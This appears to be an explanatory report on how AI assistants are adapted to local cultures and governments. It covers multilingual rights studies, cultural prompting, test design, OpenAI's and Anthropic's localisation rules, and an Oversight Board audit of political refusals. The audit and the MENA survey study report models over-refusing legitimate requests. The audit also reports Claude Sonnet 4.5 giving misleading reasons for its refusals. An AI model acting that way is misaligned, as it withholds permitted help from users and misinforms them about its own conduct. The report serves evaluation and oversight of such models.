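| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.45 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.85 | 3.35 | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| All eleven models | 2.85 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 3.39 |

All eleven models scored higher in Chinese than in English, by an average of 0.54 points. Leaving out GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, reduces the gap to about 0.45, nearly half a step on the scale.

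The scenarios named no country, so the models had no local norm to adapt to, and the differences must be a side effect of language. The models may interpret "the government" as a different government in Chinese than in English, so the differences don't prove that they give rights less weight in Chinese. A tester could rule out this explanation by naming the same country in every language.

A high score isn't always a fault. Governments may lawfully limit many rights, and plenty of people who care about human rights would accept three months of community service. A model that strongly rejected every restriction would give poor advice after a hurricane. But if a principle is meant to hold everywhere, the model should reach the same verdict on a scenario whatever language the question is in.

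Every model accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones. The models accepted limits least readily on freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition before the law, and most readily on property, freedom of movement and education. Samway and colleagues class property and movement as civil rights, so the pattern has exceptions. The education result should concern a developer who has made girls' schooling a core principle, although the scenarios involved governments, not fathers, and didn't single out girls.

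The models' responses also depended on the reason given for a restriction. Most models rejected severe restrictions in ordinary times, accepted them somewhat more during civil unrest, and accepted them most after a natural disaster. A test of core principles should therefore include the justifications that officials and relatives actually offer, because a sympathetic reason may lead a model to abandon a principle it otherwise follows.

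Standing instructions had a much larger effect than language. The team told the models to act as "a staunch defender of individual rights" or of government authority. In English, average scores under the two instructions differed by 3.10 points on a scale spanning four points. Gemma 3 27B, which was among the models most protective of rights without an instruction, endorsed nearly everything when told to defend the government. Claude Sonnet 4 still averaged only 2.4 under that instruction, but its resistance was weaker in Romanian and Chinese than in English. A company that adapts someone else's model for a particular country can thus undo most of the model's principles with one sentence. A safeguard that works in English may also work less well in the local language.

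The answer format also mattered. Samway and colleagues gave 20 of the English scenarios to four graduate students in computer science. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the students when answering with only a number, but nine did when writing a paragraph, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more than the students had. Four students is a tiny sample, and any two of them gave the same rating only about a fifth of the time. Still, a developer who tested only numeric answers would have approved models whose written advice was noticeably different.

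The study has several weaknesses. Machine translation introduced errors. For example, one scenario describes a hurricane that left much of a country "without power", but the Chinese version uses a word for authority, not electricity. GPT-4.1 wrote the scenarios and graded the replies. Its grades matched those of two human graders 80% and 62% of the time, while the humans matched each other 56% of the time, so it was a reasonable substitute for either of them. But it graded replies after translation into English, which seems to have raised the Zulu scores. The team ran the models between June and October 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. The study's exact figures are therefore a poor guide to current models, and a developer needs to test the one she plans to use.

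### What adaptation methods do to the answers

Samway and colleagues gave their models no cultural instruction. Most developers of a country version will add one, and the simplest is cultural prompting, which relies on whatever the model has learned about the country, and that can be a stereotype. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, measured how likely GPT-3 was to complete a sentence such as "In [country] getting a divorce is" with approval or disapproval. They compared the results with World Values Survey answers from 55 countries. The match was loose, though closer for rich Western countries than for others. For the other countries, GPT-3 rated wife-beating and the beating of children as more acceptable than survey respondents there did.

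A developer who relied on that model would have abandoned a core principle for a norm that the country's people did not hold. Ramezani and Xu suggest that a model may treat an act as acceptable in a country because English texts often mention the two together. GPT-3 is obsolete, but newer models also learn from what outsiders write about a place. A developer can check for this problem by comparing the model's account of a norm with a survey before letting that account influence any advice.

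A more detailed prompt describes a person, for example by age, class or politics, but the model can exaggerate how much those traits affect the person's views. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which such personas shifted a model's moral decisions substantially more than the same traits shift real people's. Political personas had the largest effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of a country's conservatives and 40% of its liberals think a wife should ask her husband before taking a job. A model might agree nearly always when playing a conservative and almost never when playing a liberal. An assistant that guessed a user was conservative would then give her the conservative answer more often than real conservatives would.

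Prompts can also have too little effect. Dao-Sy and colleagues found that a paragraph describing a country's average values barely moved a model from its default. Their method, which combines the answers from several personas, did better. They tested it on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, using people's recorded choices in 20 countries. It brought six of seven models 10 to 24% closer to those choices and the smallest model 3% closer. But a closer match is not always an improvement. Some of the dilemmas are about whether to spare fit people over frail ones, and a developer committed to people's equal worth may not want her model to copy a country's answer.

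Another method uses one model to identify local norms and a second to write the reply. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the first model to infer which norms apply to a request, using material drawn from 610 norms across 124 countries and regions. If a user asks about sunscreen, the reply may also mention what clothing people there expect. On a benchmark of cultural questions, the share of a small model's replies that reflected at least one expected norm rose from 52% to 77%. Most of that gain may not have needed the training. When two people graded a sample of the replies, using an untrained model to supply the norms, after showing it a few examples, worked about as well (75%, compared with 73% for the trained model).

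That score measures whether a reply reflects the expected norm, not whether the advice is good. "You must ask your husband" and "many husbands here expect their wives to ask" could both count as a success. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may turn a common practice into an obligation or help to perpetuate discrimination, and they want users to be able to contest a norm or decline advice based on it. A practical advantage of the method is that the norms are text, so a concerned developer can read them, reject some, and require each one to include who holds it before the second model sees it.

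Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and can do so in ways the developer didn't intend. Jinnai (2024), in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, trained three Japanese models on moral judgements by people in Japan. He then tested them on further Japanese judgements and on similar ones from the United States, Canada and Britain. The score of one model, CALM2, rose from 56% to 78% on the Japanese test and fell from 75% to 47% on the Western one.

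CALM2's Western score seems to have fallen mainly because of the language of the training material, not its moral content. When Jinnai trained the model on the same Japanese judgements translated into English, its Western score did not fall at all. The other two models improved on both tests, which also counts against the idea that one morality had displaced another. A developer who sees principles weaken after fine-tuning should check for a cause of this kind before concluding that local values are to blame. She would notice the loss only if she had retested the answers she didn't mean to change.

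### When safety training hides a norm

Training an assistant to refuse sensitive questions so that it won't endorse bad norms can also stop it from describing norms that a user needs to understand. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 survey questions for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions covered subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence, women's equality and religious tolerance. Fully trained models refused 23.9% of these, compared with 12.4% of harmless questions.

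To find out whether models could have answered the questions they refused, the team looked at the probabilities a model gave to each answer option as it began to refuse. On sensitive questions, the hidden answers in these probabilities matched local survey results slightly better than the answers models gave openly (0.718 versus 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). The difference is small, and models don't refuse questions at random. Stronger evidence came from following one model, OLMo-32B, through successive stages of training. The share of sensitive questions it refused rose from 9% to 36%, while the answers it still gave became no less accurate. The researchers could also turn refusals on and off by changing a signal inside a model. With refusals off, the model gave the previously hidden answer, so the training had blocked the knowledge without erasing it.

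Models readily answered most questions about women's equality, but their answers were far from what people in the region had said in the surveys. A prompt that gets a model to answer can't correct this, so Zahraei and colleagues expect that only training on material from the region will. The charity would need to check for both refusals and inaccurate answers, since a Saudi woman who wants to know how her in-laws are likely to react gets no help from a refusal and might come to harm by relying on a wrong answer.

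Some of these refusals were arguably correct. A third of the prompts told the model to imagine being an Algerian, for example, and a model may reasonably refuse to say in the first person that a husband may hit his wife. It has much less reason to refuse to report how many Algerians think so. When asked how an average person in the country would respond, models did answer some of the questions they had otherwise refused. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones and described opinion on the sensitive ones more accurately than any other model tested, so developers don't have to choose between safety training and accurate description.

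### From describing to deciding

A model that can describe a norm accurately may also let that norm determine its own verdict. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) offers some reassurance. It tested six models on scenarios in which a person witnesses a crime, ranging from a shove in a hallway to a serious beating or burglary, committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. For each scenario, the models answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

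The models nearly always said that reporting was right, but they predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. Asked about a best friend who breaks into a house, o3-mini said that reporting him was right but that loyalty would keep people from doing it. The models said they would themselves do what they considered right, rather than what they predicted people would do.

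*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* treats that gap as a weakness because models understand loyalty but ignore it in their decisions. The complaint is fair when a model is advising someone whose brother has shoved a man in a hallway. For core principles, though, developers want the gap, because it lets a model know what most people do without concluding that they are right. The study was in English and named no countries, so it doesn't show that the gap would persist under cultural prompting. Testers can easily reuse its questions to check this, for example by asking a model whether most husbands in a country expect their wives to ask permission to work, and then whether a wife is wrong to take a job without asking.

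A model may also answer direct questions well but behave differently in other work. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1. They also asked the models, without specifying the person's sex, to write film scenes, podcasts and other media about a person doing each job or task, and recorded whether the character was a man or a woman.

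When asked directly, the general-purpose models gave answers close to the local surveys, with an average correlation of 0.81. Those answers implied that men did 44% of the work across the 22 roles, but 66% of the characters in the models' stories were male. For cooking, men's share rose from 16% in the direct answers to 79% in the stories. The shift was large in Hindi and Yoruba, clear in Swahili and absent in Hausa. When the team asked in English for Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian characters, the shift was small enough to be chance, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed it.

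The models probably learned this from films and television, where about three-quarters of characters are men. The stories matched neither what people in those countries reported nor an equal split, so they followed neither a local norm nor a principle. Telling the models to include balanced representation made most of them overshoot towards women. It also changed GPT-5.1's correlation with the local surveys from 0.45 to −0.22, so its stories tended to reverse the local pattern. Kazemi and colleagues add that someone has to choose the target. Copying the survey repeats patterns that a society may be trying to change, while aiming for balance applies the developer's values. A developer who holds women's equal standing as a core principle needn't insist that half of all fictional engineers be women, but she does need to know what her model writes when nobody has asked it about equality.

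### Differences that come from the question

All of these results could partly reflect how researchers asked the questions. According to Samway and colleagues, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that many apparent cultural differences in models come from the design of the test. In their experiments, trivial changes of format could alter a model's answers by more than the cultural differences other researchers had reported. If a model gives a more traditional answer in Arabic, it may be reacting to the order of the options or the phrasing of the translation, and another phrasing might reverse the result.

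The objection applies to some studies more than others. Samway and colleagues asked for each verdict in a single wording, so their study can't show how much rephrasing the question in English would have changed the scores. But all eleven models' scores shifted in the same direction between English and Chinese, which random sensitivity to format would be unlikely to cause. A flaw shared by all the tests could cause it, such as a mistranslation that made the restrictions sound milder.

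A tester can answer much of the objection by measuring how much a model's answers vary when only the wording of a question changes. In an invented example, she writes five versions of each English question, all with the same meaning, and the model follows a principle in 94 to 97% of its replies, depending on the version. If five Arabic versions give 60 to 70%, the drop can't be an accident of phrasing. If the English versions had ranged from 65 to 97%, she couldn't have attributed an Arabic score of 75% to the change of language. She would have learned instead that the model doesn't follow the principle reliably in either language.

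Other precautions deal with narrower problems. Dao-Sy and colleagues presented every pair of options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for the first option. Kazemi and colleagues had native speakers translate the prompts, wrote five paraphrases of each, and ran every model twice. Repeating a question shows how much of the variation is random. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) collected five verdicts on each of 600 short texts, and 90 to 99% of the verdicts matched the majority for their text. This suggests that rewording a question is a more demanding check than repeating it.

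### A test with two sets of questions

Most of the studies above measure either how well a model fits a culture or how firmly it supports a right. A developer needs both measurements on the same model, because a model can do well on one by failing the other. She can get both by asking one set of questions about customs, where the answers should vary from place to place, and another about core principles, where they shouldn't. For a version adapted to Saudi Arabia, the work might go as follows.

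1. **Write the customs set.** It asks, for example, how to address a father-in-law, what to take to a dinner, and what most families expect of a bride. People from the country list the acceptable answers. Questions about what people think belong here too, with a recent survey as the standard, so that the test rewards accurate description.
2. **Write the principle set.** It asks whether a husband may take his wife's wages, or whether a girl should leave school when her brother stays. Some questions should come with a sympathetic excuse, such as a family illness, and some should ask for a letter or a story instead of an opinion. The developer writes down beforehand what would count as keeping the principle.
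3. **Add twins with the sexes swapped.** If the assistant objects to a husband who reads his wife's messages, it should object to a wife who reads her husband's.
4. **Match the wording across languages.** Native speakers translate the questions, and other native speakers translate them back without seeing the originals. They look especially at words like "permission", which may suggest legal consent in one language and ordinary courtesy in another.
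5. **Separate language from country.** Each question goes to the model in English and in Arabic, with and without the information that the user lives in Saudi Arabia.
6. **Repeat.** Each question gets five wordings and four replies to each wording, so 20 replies in all. If there are options to choose from, their order changes.
7. **Grade in the original language.** Native speakers, including women of different ages, grade a sample without knowing which model wrote which reply. Another model can grade the rest if it agrees with the human graders about as often as they agree with one another.

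The twins in the third step matter because unequal treatment doesn't always favour men. Sharma and colleagues took 11,270 accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and rewrote each to vary the sex of the writer and the other person. Changing only the sexes altered 5 to 19% of the verdicts, depending on the model. In all four models, the odds that the writer was blamed were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman. When the writer was a woman, the odds fell by 9 to 52%. A developer who tested only for hostility to women would have missed this bias. The accounts came from one English-language forum, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown, but the method works in any language where testers can swap the sexes without making the story absurd.

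Some swaps don't produce an exactly equivalent question. If a Saudi woman and her brother each ask about a guardian's consent to their marriage, the legal parts of the answers should differ because the law treats them differently. The grader should compare only what the assistant says about whose wishes deserve respect.

The pass mark can differ between the sets. A developer might pass a customs question if most of the 20 replies fit the country, but require at least 19 to uphold the principle in a principles question. A user usually sees one reply, so if six in 20 tell a wife that her husband may take her wages, nearly a third of the wives who ask will be told this.

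### Three models compared

Suppose a developer has three candidate models for a country version and runs 100 questions of each kind in the original English version and in the country version. The figures in this example are invented.

| Invented results | Slides | Imposes | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs right, original version | 90 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Customs right, country version | 86 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
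| Principles kept, original version | 96 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Principles kept, country version | 61 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Agrees with local majority, country version | 185 of 200 | 103 of 200 | 151 of 200 |

In the original version, nobody could tell the three models apart. In the country version, the sliding model still gets the customs right, but its score on principles falls from 96 to 61, too large a drop to be chance in a set of 100 questions. It answers against the principle on at least 35 questions where it had followed it before. The imposing model's answers still follow the principles, but it gives the wrong advice about most customs. It might tell a bride to call her father-in-law by his first name, for example. The third model changes its answers on customs and hardly changes them on principles, where its fall from 95 to 93 could easily be chance.

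The last row scores each model by its agreement with local opinion, the common measure of cultural fit. In this invented country, the majority rejects the principle on 40 of the 100 principle questions. The sliding model keeps the principle on the 60 where the majority supports it and on only one of the others, so it agrees with the majority 99 times. Adding its 86 correct customs gives 185. The third model keeps the principle on the same 60 questions and on 33 of the other 40, so it agrees with the majority 67 times, and its total with customs is 151. A developer using this measure would choose the sliding model, which scores highest because it gives up the principle where the majority rejects it. A developer who looked only at principles would make the opposite mistake and choose the model that imposes, which scores 95 to the third model's 93.

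Refusals need a separate column in the results, because a model that declined every question about marriage would never endorse a husband's veto, and a careless grader might count that as upholding the principle. Such a model would also fail to give the charity's users the legal facts they came for.

The pattern of failures suggests what to repair. If the sliding model keeps its principles in Arabic until the prompt mentions Saudi Arabia, the problem is its response to the country's name, and the developer can rewrite the cultural prompt to ask what people there believe without asking the model to adopt those beliefs. If the principles weaken in Arabic even when nobody mentions a country, she probably has to train the model further in Arabic or choose another. For the imposing model, she can first ask it directly what the custom is. If it answers correctly, new instructions may be enough.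 If it doesn't, it needs local material, and Zahraei and colleagues give her reason to doubt that a better prompt will supply it.

She should rerun both sets whenever the model, the prompt or the fine-tuning changes, and keep some questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. The invented test also included only single-turn conversations. The father who wants his daughter out of school may accept one refusal and then return with better arguments, so a principle that holds in the first reply also needs testing against a user who persists.

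Repeating the test won't settle whether a question belongs with the customs or the principles. Most people would put forms of address among the customs, and a husband's control of his wife's wages among the principles. The expectation that an unmarried daughter will live with her parents is harder to place, since some women value it and others can't escape it. If the developer calls it a custom, a model that defends the daughter's freedom to leave will lose marks for imposing. If she calls it a principle, a model that helps a contented daughter stay at home may lose marks for sliding. She can split the question, treating where daughters usually live as a custom and whether a daughter may leave as a principle. Where that doesn't work, she can report the disputed questions separately and ask women in the country to review how she sorted them.

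## Responding when a government asks for local limits

A model that passes both sets of questions can still lose its principles if a government later asks the company to change it. Officials often make such requests in the name of culture. Suppose a ministry writes that, out of respect for national values, an assistant must stop encouraging unmarried couples to live together, stop recommending gambling sites, and stop writing jokes about the president. Most people in the country do disapprove of unmarried couples living together, and gambling is a crime there, but the ban on jokes mainly benefits the president.

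### Custom, law and the interest of rulers

Before answering, the developer has to find out which of the government's demands are based on a widely shared custom, which on a law, and which on the interests of people in power. Pak-Hang Wong warned that officials may use culture as an excuse, but the developer still needs evidence to recognise when they do.

Evidence of a custom comes from the people who live with it, including those it restricts, and is less reliable when they can't answer freely. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick asked people in China about the Communist Party both directly and through list experiments, the method the Saudi researchers used to conceal individual answers. More than 90% expressed support when asked directly, but the list experiments indicated support of 50 to 70%. The two methods had produced similar results in the Saudi survey, so the gap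 in China suggests that many respondents there were being careful. A ministry's claim that the public reveres its leaders therefore needs evidence from people who could answer without fear.

Legal requirements are easier to check than claims about local values. Officials can name the statute and the penalty, and a local lawyer can find out whether courts enforce it. An informal request from an official doesn't establish a legal requirement. But even a law doesn't prove that people share the value behind it. Article 1117 of Iran's Civil Code, for example, binds wives whether or not they approve of it.

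Rulers rarely admit to acting in their own interest, so the developer has to look at whom a rule protects and whether people can safely campaign against it. A ban on jokes about the president is suspicious if it still allows jokes about opposition politicians. A request is also suspicious if it arrives just before an election or if the ministry wants to keep it secret. None of these signs is conclusive. The police may have good reason for secrecy during a fraud investigation, for example.

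Custom, law and political interest can also support the same rule. Thailand punishes each insult to the monarchy with three to fifteen years in prison, and many Thais sincerely revere the king. But in 2023 the Move Forward party won more seats than any other after promising to soften the law, and the following year the Constitutional Court dissolved the party over that campaign. A developer therefore can't treat the ban as the settled wish of the Thai people, though she can reasonably have an assistant refer to the king politely and warn users about the penalties.

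### What OpenAI lets a country version change

OpenAI published rules for localised versions of ChatGPT in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026). Its OpenAI for Countries programme is testing a version for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum. Localised versions should respect local laws and reflect local norms and values. They may change the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

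These promises depend on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a longer public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave and ranks the rules by authority. No instruction can override the root rules, and only OpenAI can change the system rules just below them. Developers and users can override many of the rest, and context alone can override guidelines, the lowest rank. In the October 2025 edition, localisation may never override anything above a guideline "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a newer edition that December, so the wording may have changed.

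The rule on obeying local law is a system rule, so it ranks below the root rules. It must also be consistent with what OpenAI calls its red lines, which prohibit using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding people's participation in civic life. In principle, then, no law could make ChatGPT help the police find dissidents. Objectivity and honesty rank below the local-law rule, so a law could override both. The October edition uses the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 as an example of a subject the assistant should discuss frankly. In a country that banned the subject, ChatGPT could apparently withhold an account of the killings, as long as it told the user it had done so.

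Another sentence in the same rule makes this less certain. Even when a law requires changes, the assistant must avoid "undermining users' ability to form informed opinions", which is what a ban on criticising a ruler is meant to do. OpenAI would have to disobey many censorship laws to apply this sentence strictly, but the sentence would protect very little if the company obeyed them. OpenAI hasn't explained which it would do.

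The fairness rule, which is a root rule, also has a legal exception. When the assistant helps someone make a decision, it must not discriminate by protected traits such as sex "unless legally or contextually required". OpenAI gives the uncontroversial example of age limits, but under the same wording ChatGPT could recommend only men to an employer in a country that bars women from certain jobs. An assistant has to tell the employer what the law is. A developer who holds women's equal standing as a core principle would also want it to avoid suggesting that the women were less suitable.

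A government can also influence a model as a customer, without passing a law. The limits on localisation apply to consumer products such as ChatGPT, but OpenAI only encourages other developers and organisations to follow them. A developer may tell a model to argue for one side of a political question, and the October edition acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A government that bought access to a model could likewise tell it to argue for the government's own view. The promise to announce legal omissions wouldn't help users then, because no law would have required the slant. Only the red lines and OpenAI's policies on how customers use its models would restrict this.

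### The Emirati version

On the day OpenAI posted its localisation policy, the news site Semafor described a possible test of it. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the two companies were fine-tuning a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI officials said the version was for the Emirati government's use. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The companies were still working out the details.

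The political line would be the clearest sign that rulers' interests were shaping the product. Shared custom might explain a preference for formal greetings or caution about alcohol, but it can't explain why a chatbot should agree with the government's foreign policy. The people negotiating also had more than one interest in the outcome. Albergotti notes that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the national security adviser. A G42-backed investment firm bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

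Ordinary users in the Emirates would keep the global ChatGPT. Where Emirati law prohibits something, OpenAI plans to adjust the answer and tell the user about the restriction. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request broke the law. That message would disclose the refusal, but it could still mislead the user if the law banned only promotion and she had asked for information. A developer complying with such a law would need to limit its restrictions to what the law covers.

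Notices are also less useful against fine-tuning. A filter can announce that it deleted a paragraph, but when a model is trained to describe a ruler favourably, there is no deletion to report. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) repeats a commitment never to use system messages, the standing instructions OpenAI gives a model, to deliberately compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. Fine-tuning doesn't use these messages, and the Emirati version is for a government. The February rule against changing the balance of facts would cover fine-tuning only if OpenAI applied it to a product for officials.

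By early November 2026, news outlets hadn't reported a launch of the Emirati version, though the partnership had grown. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes a five-year agreement between OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 group company, to spread OpenAI's Frontier platform through government, business and education. Another project will make government rules machine-readable so that AI can help officials check permit applications. Its first trial covers food imports, and officials still make the final decision. These projects don't involve a political line, but they may lead Emirati pupils and civil servants to use OpenAI's models mostly through accounts run by institutions, where OpenAI doesn't require that its promises to consumers apply.

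### Anthropic's constitution and state-backed models

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, has no comparable rules for country versions. The first edition, from 2023, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and told the model to prefer replies less likely to offend a non-Western audience. A ministry could have cited either one to support its request. The January 2026 edition relies more on judgement. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to act in ways that people with very different outlooks could accept. Anthropic also hopes that, if there is a true ethics that binds people of every culture, Claude will be good by that standard.

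The discussion of power is the most useful part of the 2026 text for a developer. It says Claude should judge whether someone is using power legitimately by asking whether the process is widely recognised as fair, whether the power remains subject to real checks, and whether its holders act openly. It adds that Claude's support for checks and balances needn't depend on what the law currently requires. A ruler who bans criticism of himself by decree would do badly on the first two questions even if the decree was valid law. Companies that build on Claude may restrict what it discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

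Outsiders can more easily check whether OpenAI follows its rules, because they can see when a notice is missing, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether Claude judged legitimacy well. Anthropic's approach covers requests that nobody wrote a rule for, but a user in Riyadh can't tell from it which Saudi laws Anthropic would obey.

State-backed developers tend to treat local values as a selling point. HUMAIN, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025 and advertised its knowledge of Islamic culture and values as well as its fluency in Arabic. Abu Dhabi's Inception42 and Microsoft built Seraj, a model for governments and businesses, by further training GPT-4.1 on Arabic material about language, culture and safety. Many Arabic speakers have good reason to want such products, because a model that can distinguish between schools of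 Islamic law or interpret Gulf dialects is more useful to them.

A phrase like "Islamic values" doesn't specify whose interpretation is meant. When the charity's 23-year-old asks whether she may refuse to marry her cousin, an assistant that follows the Grand Mufti's declaration against forced marriage will support her, while one trained mainly on texts about obeying one's father may not. The company could describe either assistant as reflecting Islamic values. It would need to publish how its assistant answers such questions and which scholars and women it consulted.

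China went furthest in putting values into law. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the political system. The official list of those values includes harmony and friendship, which many Chinese people would endorse. But the same provision protects the ruling party from challenge, so a company that accepts the values as a package accepts that protection too.

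### The Oversight Board's audit

A government may not need to ask for limits if a model already avoids criticising it. The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that rules on Meta's content decisions, looked for such avoidance in ten models from six companies. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), compares five jurisdictions that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

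In March 2026 the researchers sent seven requests in English from an internet address in Australia, using servers mostly in the United States. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a leader, and two asked the model to justify violence or joke about it. Each request named one of four targets per jurisdiction, for example the king, a named politician, a ruling party or the government in general. With five repetitions, the team collected 13,524 replies. It counted evasions, such as a limerick that contained no criticism, as refusals.

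On average, models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but individual models behaved very differently.

| Refusals of flyers and limericks | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
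| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1, also among the ten, refused nearly half of even the requests about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. GPT-5.2 was about equally cautious with every government, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. Only one of the two Gemini models, both made by Google, treated the two groups differently, so unequal treatment isn't an unavoidable result of how companies build these systems.

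The reason a model gives for refusing can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king. It sometimes explained that it made no such flyers about any political leader, but it made all five against Donald Trump and all five against Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro cited laws against insulting royalty in most of its refusals about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. These replies don't prove that either company had written such a rule, because the Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, which users can't easily know.

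On the three requests for opinions, models refused 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive governments. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government and usually cited human rights, yet it advised against protesting in all five restrictive jurisdictions. Concern for the user's safety may explain some of this. Of the 232 replies that advised against protesting a restrictive government, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such replies about permissive ones. Another factor seems to have influenced DeepSeek's models on China, since they advised against every protest aimed at its leaders or institutions.

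### How much the audit proves

In a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The raw percentages imply odds only about three times as high, partly because some models refuse almost nothing and others refuse a great deal, which makes the effect look smaller in a simple average. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27) because there were only ten jurisdictions.

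The Oversight Board states several other limits. It used few prompts, all in English, and didn't vary the user's location. It tested the underlying models with the hosting companies' extra filters switched off, so people using an app might see different behaviour. It can't say whether the pattern came from training text, safety training or a deliberate choice, and companies change their models often. Meta, which made one of the models, funds the Board through an irrevocable trust but had no part in the research, and an outside firm reviewed the work.

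The results for Taiwan don't fit well with the idea that models are copying restrictive laws. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. Models may be avoiding whatever their training marked as politically sensitive, which often overlaps with what a government punishes. The effect on users' speech would be similar, but the remedy would be different, because deleting a rule about Thai law, for example, wouldn't fix a general tendency to avoid sensitive topics.

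The claim that restrictions reached an Australian user also needs care, because a model doesn't normally receive the internet address that a request comes from. The prompt mentions a protest in Thailand and asks for a flyer, which suggests that the user is in Thailand or about to go there. A refusal might then be a clumsy attempt to keep that person out of prison. This can't explain why models also refused some limericks, though less often than flyers. It also doesn't justify the refusals, since a model could instead warn the user about the law, ask where she plans to hand out the flyer, and let her decide.

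Countries chosen for their different laws also differ in other ways. English text contains far more criticism of Donald Trump than of the King of Cambodia, so a model has more of it to imitate. To reduce that problem, the Board asked about institutions as well as named people, but it didn't report the two sets of results separately. A larger study could compare countries that are similarly prominent in English text but have different laws.

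### Deference that no government requested

When a government makes a formal request, the company can publish it, a lawyer can contest it, and users can learn which country it applies to. If a model picked up deference to a government in training, there is no request to publish or contest. OpenAI's promised notices wouldn't cover a refusal that no law required and nobody at the company chose. This deference can also affect users in other countries. An exile in Brisbane has the right to print a leaflet about Saudi prisons, but her assistant might refuse to help. The Oversight Board points out that companies building products on the same model may find such a restriction hard to remove. They may not know about it unless they test for it.

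A study in *Nature* by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues helps to explain where some of this deference comes from. They first compared commercial models' answers in different languages, and found that the models were more favourable to a government when the language belonged to a country with less press freedom. That is only a correlation, and people in those countries may simply like their governments more. So the researchers looked closely at China, and found that large collections of training material contained text the state had scripted or curated. When they trained an open model further on such text, its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more positive. This experiment is better evidence of cause than the comparison between countries, because the researchers controlled what they added.

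Commercial models also gave more positive answers about Chinese politics in Chinese than in English. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text they trained the models on, so the study can't prove that state media caused this gap. But it shows how a government could influence a model without contacting its developer, by filling the web with its own articles and keeping other articles off it. The study also adds to the doubts about treating a model's answers in a language as its speakers' opinions, since an answer in Arabic or Chinese may sound like a local norm when it repeats a ministry's press release.

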